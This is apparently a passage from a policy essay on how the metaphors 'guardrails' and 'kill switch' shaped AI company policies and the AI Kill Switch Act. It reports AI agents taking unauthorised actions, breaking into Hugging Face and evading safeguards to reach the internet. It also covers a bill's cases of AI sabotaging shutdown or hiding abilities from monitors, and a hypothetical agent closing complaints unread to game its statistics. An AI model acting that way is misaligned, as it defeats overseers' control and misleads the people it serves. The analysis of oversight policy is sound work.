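In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the promise, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That month the company turned on its level 3 safeguards, including filters for chemical and biological weapons.

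### Why Anthropic withdrew it

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

It had turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which in the lift comparison means that the speed sensor was unreliable. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

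Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. It thought a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

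Firstpost quotes Jared Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is close to the excuse that the 2023 footnote ruled out, although Kaplan was talking about whether stopping would help, and the footnote was about which risks are acceptable.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with public safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

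Semafor reported that a member of Anthropic's board explained the change with another metaphor, saying the company would no longer tie itself to the mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be let go. This works because other people control the ropes. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a process for changing it, so the company could always release itself from its commitments.

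Critics can fairly say that Anthropic loosened the ropes just before they would have started to hurt. Anthropic itself says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. It argues that it would otherwise have had to break its promise or define those levels so weakly that they were easy to meet. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, mostly accepts this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow. The paper also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

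### Two pauses without a promise

After withdrawing the promise, Anthropic held back training at least twice within the year. In July 2026 it disclosed that its agents had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

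In the second case, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised its safety standard for the next generation of models. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

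| Date | What Anthropic said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | It would pause if its models outran its safeguards | Published safety levels and tests |
| May 2025 | It would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Turned on its level 3 safeguards |
| February 2026 | Stopping alone made little sense | Withdrew the promise and began publishing risk reports |
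| June 2026 | Leading companies should slow down or pause together | Prepared to sell shares to the public |
| July to September 2026 | The industry needed a slower pace | Paused some training for several weeks |
| November 2026 | The law should limit the pace of AI | Sold shares, then announced a delay to its next model |

In the November delay, training had to wait because the safeguards weren't good enough, which is close to what the 2023 policy would have required. But in 2023 the company had published the condition in advance, while in November 2026 it set the standard itself and announced the result afterwards. Amodei's essay contains a sort of pause commitment. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't check what the company believes the way they could, at least in principle, check a test score.

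The table doesn't show that any of the words caused any of the acts. Anthropic spoke of "safety guardrails" in 2023, when it promised to pause, and Amodei spoke of "societal guardrails" in November 2026, after the company had withdrawn the promise and then delayed training anyway. Since the word stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain why the conduct changed. It referred first to rules that Anthropic imposed on itself and later to rules that society should impose on everybody. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) uses the word in its headline for an essay that is mostly about going slower.

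### How to read the delay

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety said the company was "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cite the February decision.

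Others have tied Anthropic's warnings to its share sale. The sale raised $81 billion, the largest such offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for the sale only days before its June call for a slowdown, and that outside observers saw the warning as a way to raise the company's value. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay the sale.

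The timing is suggestive but has other possible explanations. A company that expected its technology to become extremely powerful would have reason both to warn people and to raise money. Announcing a delay less than two weeks after listing also seems unlikely to please shareholders, unless they think the delay reduces the risk of an expensive accident.

A better test is how much the pause sets the company back. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, given how close together the leading companies are. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose nearly half its lead. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether this might be "safety-washing". Perhaps the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on their later training anyway, in which case the pause would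 set it back very little. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might be able to settle this, but they would need to see the original schedule and how the company used its chips during the pause. Another commenter thought a fake pause would be so flagrant that an employee would expose it.

Roger Dearnaley argued in the same discussion that moving 100 people is harder to explain away, since their old teams have to manage without them. He also used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60 percent chance when only its rivals do, stopping alone is a bad bet. That follows from the numbers, but each company could believe the same about its rivals. If they all think they are 20 points safer than the others, most of them must be wrong, and none of them will stop.

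Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, says it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't. Amodei admits to many mistakes, but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), models that reach a "high" level of dangerous capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those at a "critical" level need them during development too. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind said in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar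 ones. Both companies had written rivals' behaviour into their policies before Anthropic cited it as a reason for changing its own.

OpenAI has also held back training. Lotz reports that in September 2026 the company delayed its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. AInauten's *OpenAI Slows Down Work on a New AI Model* covered an earlier delay to tighten safety measures, and its German headline described the company as stepping on the brakes. AInauten welcomed the decision but complained that OpenAI had not published its criteria or test results, so outsiders could not check them.

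The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have each slowed down alone for several weeks. A company can apparently survive a short delay, but it is unclear whether it could survive a long one.

### What the companies write about safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied the language of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic using critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text presents power and responsibility, including what it leaves out. They searched the companies' websites for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results for each company. After removing irrelevant pages, they had 75 documents dating from July 2025 or earlier, of which 38 were updates such as blog posts and 28 were opinion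 pieces. Two of the researchers developed a set of codes by reading samples separately and comparing their results, and one of them then applied the codes to all the documents.

De and colleagues found that the companies write at length about responsibility and much less clearly about accountability. Responsibility here means looking after future safety, which the companies share with users, governments and civil society. The documents seldom make clear who would be accountable for harm that has already happened. Google, for instance, advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies welcomed regulation in general, but Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible". They also described safety as a process that can never be complete before release. This is probably true, but it also gives them an explanation in advance for anything that goes wrong.

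The companies' metaphors came largely from other dangerous technologies. Anthropic compared testing AI to monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and test-flying new aircraft. Google described a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet and a robot barista that throws the cup because that delivers the coffee fastest. The robot examples illustrate well how a machine can meet its target and still fail.

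The comparison with aircraft has an implication that the companies may not want. An airliner's test flights matter because a regulator can refuse to let it carry passengers. Karpf makes the same objection to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank supervisors, whom banks obey because the government can punish them. Both comparisons include the inspection but omit the penalty, though Amodei has since asked for a law that would let the government block a model.

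The study is limited because De and colleagues relied on a search engine to select the documents, and other researchers might interpret them differently. The study covers only what the companies published, so it can't show whether firms that wrote vaguely about accountability also behaved worse. The documents also aren't always self-serving. Google, for example, wrote that for some uses of AI it would be "undemocratic" to let companies alone set the standards.

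### When a safety claim becomes evidence

If a company won't say who is responsible for harm, a court may decide. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone.

This makes entailments legally important. "Our chatbot has guardrails" is literally true of almost any chatbot, but the FTC can also consider what a reasonable customer would take it to mean. If parents conclude that the chatbot will not discuss suicide methods with a child, and it does, the company may be in legal trouble even though it never made that promise. A vague boast is usually safer for the company than a specific claim, because courts tend to assume that nobody relies on vague boasts.

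In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI to seek evidence of possible violations of consumer protection law. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

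Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

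To prove deception, the states will have to connect particular statements to what customers believed and show that the product fell short. Harmful conversations alone aren't enough, because a probabilistic filter will sometimes fail even if the company described it accurately. OpenAI's best defense would be evidence that it told customers how often its protections fail.

Lawsuits of this kind could make safety language better or worse. Publishing an error rate helps a company's customers, but it also gives its opponents a number to check. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer a word like "guardrails", unless courts decide that customers reasonably expect a guardrail to work.

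## How the metaphors entered laws and bills

Lawmakers can give a bill any title, and the title usually gets more attention than the clauses. A bill named after a kill switch may give officials a much wider power than shutting a system down, or no power at all. A reader has to check the clauses for who may give an order, what they must establish first, what they may order and who can overturn it.

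### How an analogy reaches the law

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a slave, a weapon and the new electricity, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He notes what each one tends to make policymakers think about. People who see AI as a product, for example, think of product safety rules, which don't address risks that arise during development. The 55 analogies describe AI itself rather than its safeguards, but metaphors such as guardrails and kill switches could affect policy in the same ways.

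Maas describes five ways a metaphor can affect a technology and its regulation. It can influence what engineers and investors build. The phrase "computer on wheels", for example, helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. A metaphor can also influence which scholars study a technology, help put an issue on the political agenda, and affect which remedies politicians consider. Finally, it can affect how legislators write a law and how judges apply it. People who sued the makers of AI image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Others replied that such a program is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, and that taking measurements would probably not infringe copyright.

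Maas's best-known example is "cyberspace". For over a decade the US military described the internet as a domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space. Armed forces normally have a command for each domain they fight in. According to Maas, the framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command and affected how lawyers applied international law to cyber operations. But armed forces that wanted a larger role also had a reason to choose a word that implied one. A case study like this shows that a metaphor and a policy fit together, but it provides much less evidence about which produced the other.

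A vivid name doesn't guarantee that a law will pass. Maas notes that campaigners who stressed gruesome injuries helped to get blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines banned, but had less success with "killer robots". A vague term can sometimes be more effective, because people who disagree about nearly everything else can all support "ethical AI".

### Australia's mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Companies would have had to set up a process for accountability, manage their risks, protect their systems and data, test their systems and monitor them in use, keep records, and undergo assessments to certify that they complied. The other four duties were to allow human oversight, tell people when they were dealing with AI, let people affected by AI challenge the outcome,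 and share information with other companies in the supply chain.

A roadside guardrail marks a fixed limit, but most of the ten duties required companies to follow a good process and let them set the limits themselves. Two firms with the same product could both have complied and reached different decisions about what to let it do. The assessment came closest to being a barrier, but only if failing it would have kept a system off the market.

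The government used "guardrails" for management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Crum call a leash and recommend instead of guardrails. If the metaphor had determined the remedy, the list should have been full of bans and fixed limits. The word may still have helped get the proposal onto the agenda, since almost nobody is against guardrails. The government also used the word for a voluntary standard, although drivers can't choose whether a road has a barrier. Nine of the standard's ten guardrails are much the same as the mandatory ones.

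In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended pausing the plan for mandatory guardrails until the government had checked existing laws for gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute instead, so Australia entered 2026 without mandatory guardrails. By then, officials had rewritten the voluntary guardrails as six "practices". The Commission saw mandatory guardrails as a cost to the economy, even though the word is meant to reassure people by suggesting traffic that moves freely.

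American legislators have applied the word "guardrails" to a bill even further removed from its meaning. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* reports that Senator Brian Schatz led a group of six senators in introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, short for "Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards". The bill would repeal an order by President Trump that seeks to prevent states from regulating AI, but it would leave the states to create any actual guardrails.

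### California's "full shutdown"

American legislators proposed kill switches for AI before the summer of 2026. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, which applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train. Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which journalists called a kill switch. This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control.

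The bill required developers to write down in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could shut a model down directly, but if a developer broke the law, the state's attorney general could sue and ask a court for an order. Companies that publish their models' weights had worried about having to switch off copies they could not reach, and the final wording covered only models the developer controlled.

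Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a "false sense of security". In his veto letter, he did not object to the shutdown clause. He wrote that "proactive guardrails should be implemented", which committed him to much less than the bill would have. A year later he signed a successor, Senate Bill 53, which has no shutdown clause but requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

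The European Union had meanwhile enacted a rule much closer to the red button on a lathe. Its AI Act of 2024 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and that the system halt in a safe state. The rule applies to an individual system and the people in charge of it, and does not make any government official responsible for stopping it.

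### The summer of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says the intruder was a combination of OpenAI's GPT and a model the company had not yet released. According to LawAI (2026), Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain AI agents over the following weeks.

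Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Lieu told reporters that the bill dealt with a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). In his description, the kill switch is the next layer of protection after the guardrails have failed.

Supporters of the bill added more metaphors in the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network repeated Schumpeter's argument that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and said the bill would let American AI accelerate. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted both hands on the wheel and a foot ready at the brake. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who worries about human extinction, called the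 bill a step in the right direction.

Beall wants AI to speed up, and Leahy fears where it is going. Both can support a kill switch because the phrase leaves open how often anyone should use it. Maas attributes this kind of agreement to vague terms. Their agreement may end the first time people argue about an actual shutdown.

### What the Kill Switch Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains the phrase "kill switch" only in its short title. The section that would become law is headed "Shutdown-capability standard and graduated deployment-corrections framework".

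The bill would apply to AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through its cybersecurity agency, could revise both definitions. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all access to it, suspend particular users and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

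There are four kinds of covered incident:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

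POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models "that the government deems too dangerous". The bill is narrower than that because DHS must determine that an incident has already occurred, but it is also wider because only one of the four kinds of incident requires anyone to be hurt. For example, a company's agent that was told to answer customers' complaints might start closing them unread to improve its statistics. Nobody would call this an emergency, but it might count as a loss of control because the agent is pursuing an unintended goal.

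Once DHS has made that determination, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, it could order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill's examples are stopping the model and cutting off users. DHS must also consider requiring companies to be able to respond in graduated steps. These could include throttling a system (running it more slowly or with less computing power), disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

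This list contains all four devices. Throttling is a kind of brake, disabling an ability is close to a guardrail, and the backup is a seat belt. The drafters seem to have understood that a sudden stop can do harm, and the bill directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. The "kill" in the title is also misleading, because a company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights.

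A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If it did not, the request would fail. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. DHS would have to verify that the company had complied and report to Congress on every order.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A model that earns $500 million a year brings in only about $1.4 million a day, but one that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in more each day than the maximum fine. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, and for the largest companies that would matter more than the fine.

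### The incidents behind the bill

Lieu and Moran say in their press release that the bill addresses the attack on Hugging Face and the dispute over Claude Fable 5, but the bill's text does not fit either very well.

The bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI was not yet offering to anyone. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. One of the models also seems to have been on sale already. But a court might disagree, and it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

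Reporting would also be slow. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. With another 15 days to report it, the company might not have told DHS for 19 days.

In the Fable case, researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, but the model had not gone out of control or killed anyone. DHS could call that a loss-of-control scenario only by arguing that a model pursues an unintended goal when it helps a user in a forbidden way. According to the press release, the bill is for systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the emergency power is for incidents that have occurred.

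Lieu said in August that the continuing hacks made the bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). He spoke of closed-weight models, but the bill would also cover open-weight models that met the same tests of computing cost, revenue and availability through a hosted service or something similar. When DHS updated the definitions, it would have to consider how companies make a model's weights available.

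### Other governments and other bills

Scribner (2026) reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that Trump was also hinting at such technology by September, saying that we "always have something to stop them". Several quite different proposals appeared within about ten days.

On September 9 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which concerns businesses and federal agencies that want to find and stop unauthorised agents inside their own networks (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The bill would give an agent's potential victims the means to stop it. When Hugging Face was attacked, the company itself detected and stopped the attack.

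Hale (2026) reported on September 14, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation that gives the article its title goes on to say that those superintelligences would be created in the US. This is a fair point, because British officials could cut power to a data centre in Britain or block access to a model there, but they could not stop a company from training or running the model in California. But an agent that attacks a British hospital may well be running on British computers, in which case a local switch could help.

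In the US Senate, Rand Paul blocked an AI kill switch bill from his fellow Republican John Kennedy, citing risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. Bolt (2026) agrees with Paul in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

On September 18 Newsom, who had vetoed the shutdown clause two years earlier, issued an executive order. His office said it would speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". Recommendations followed on November 18. Neither document is a statute. A governor can direct state agencies but would normally need legislation to impose a new duty on private developers, so the phrase "advance the creation" is important.

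Feldgoise and colleagues list Newsom's order, Lieu's bill, a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean and Senate Bill 5417 as recent proposals to require kill switches. They add that only some of the proposals would let officials order a company to use one. The term "kill switch" is therefore used for two very different policies, one that only requires a company to have a switch and one that also lets the government order its use.

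As of late November, Lieu's bill was still in committee. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its session ended.

### Who decides, what goes off, and when

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October 2026 article by Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier on the legal site Lawfare, identified three matters that lawmakers had left dangerously unclear: who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The table adds a fourth, review, and includes the June order against Anthropic, the only case here in which a government had a leading model switched off.

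| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Order against Anthropic (June 2026) | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer, or a court if the state sues | The Commerce Department | DHS, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What goes off? | Training, and all copies the developer controls | Foreign nationals' access, and in practice everybody's | Anything from one account to the whole system |
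| When is it justified? | When the developer's own written conditions are met | When the department sees a threat to national security | After a covered incident |
| Who can review it? | The courts, in a lawsuit | In practice, the department, after talks with the company | DHS within days, then a federal appeals court |

The AI Kill Switch Act is quite precise about who can order a shutdown and deliberately flexible about what gets shut down. It is weakest on when a shutdown can be ordered, because "a goal that is not a goal intended" could describe almost any serious malfunction. The bill also doesn't specify when an order ends. An order to stop a train usually ends when the track is clear, but DHS would have no test for deciding that a model was safe to switch back on.

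None of the three columns covers how to carry out a shutdown if the company refuses or has lost control. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine the most literal method, cutting the electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough. Officials would have to find the right building, and in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. If a company would not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. They argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it.

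### "On a whim"

*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) says in its subtitle that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is unfair to the bill, which requires a finding, consultation with two other officials, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to a court.

The details support a better civil-liberties objection. Companies would have to be able to suspend any user whom they or DHS identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, or just of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, an emergency order could include such a suspension. If DHS cut off a journalist who was using a model to study leaked documents, the company would have to tell the journalist about the order if practicable. But only the company could appeal, and it might not want to quarrel with its regulator. Information the company gave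 DHS would also be exempt from freedom of information requests. Orders would have to be proportionate, which offers some protection, but DHS would be the first to judge whether its own order met that requirement.

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen begin their Washington Examiner article, which dismisses the kill switch as science fiction, with a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and locks out its owners. A story like this makes a shutdown seem obviously right, because the reader knows from the start that the AI is causing the harm. Real officials would have to act before they were sure of that.

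The sponsors' best argument is that the government has already shut down a model without any of these safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which Rozenshtein made the same complaint. Lieu's office calls the use of export law "awkward", and Lieu wants "clear authority and process". The bill would protect both civil liberties and safety better than the June order did. However, it would leave the export controls in place, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still send a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

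### Did the phrase matter?

The phrase "kill switch" may have shaped these proposals, or it may only have named a demand that the incidents created. California offers a rough test, because the same governor had to respond to nearly the same idea, under the same popular name, in 2024 and 2026. He vetoed the bill that contained it in 2024 and ordered work on it in 2026.

Since the phrase was available both times, it cannot explain the difference by itself. Senate Bill 53 supports this. In 2025, before the incidents, California's legislators left out the shutdown clause, and there was little sign that the phrase was sustaining interest in the idea. Something else must have changed by 2026, and the obvious candidate is the incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies.

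The test is weaker than it looks, though. Newsom vetoed a whole bill and gave reasons that had little to do with shutdowns, so the veto does not show that he or the public opposed a kill switch. California's legislature had passed the clause, while Lieu's bill had not got that far by late November 2026. Newsom was also nearing the end of his term, models had become far more capable, and issuing an executive order is politically easier for a governor than signing a law that companies could fight in court. With only two cases and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much the incidents contributed.

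The copy of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure therefore probably did not inspire the bill, though it must have helped to publicise it. This timing would explain why the bill's text fits the attack on Hugging Face so badly. The June order is a more likely inspiration. Rozenshtein and others were already calling it a kill switch without rules in mid-June, and a month later Lieu's staff had drafted a bill that included rules and used the name "kill switch".

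The phrase "kill switch" seems to have had a modest influence when politicians chose among remedies. Wintermeier argues in *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think* that the metaphor is seductive and hides how models work and get out of control. The failures at OpenAI might have led lawmakers to write rules for how companies contain and monitor their tests, but a bill about switching off products already on the market was ready first, and its name made it sound like an answer to what had just happened. The phrase did not dictate the bill's contents, since the drafters included throttling, backups and several other things that no switch does. The government also did not need the phrase to act, because the order that took Fable 5 offline was an export control.

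Better evidence would have to come from the people who wrote the bills. Earlier drafts would show whether the name or the powers came first, and whether anybody considered a bill about testing. If Congress passes the act, its name may also affect how judges interpret it, because the bill does not define "shut down" and American courts sometimes consult a statute's title when its wording is unclear.
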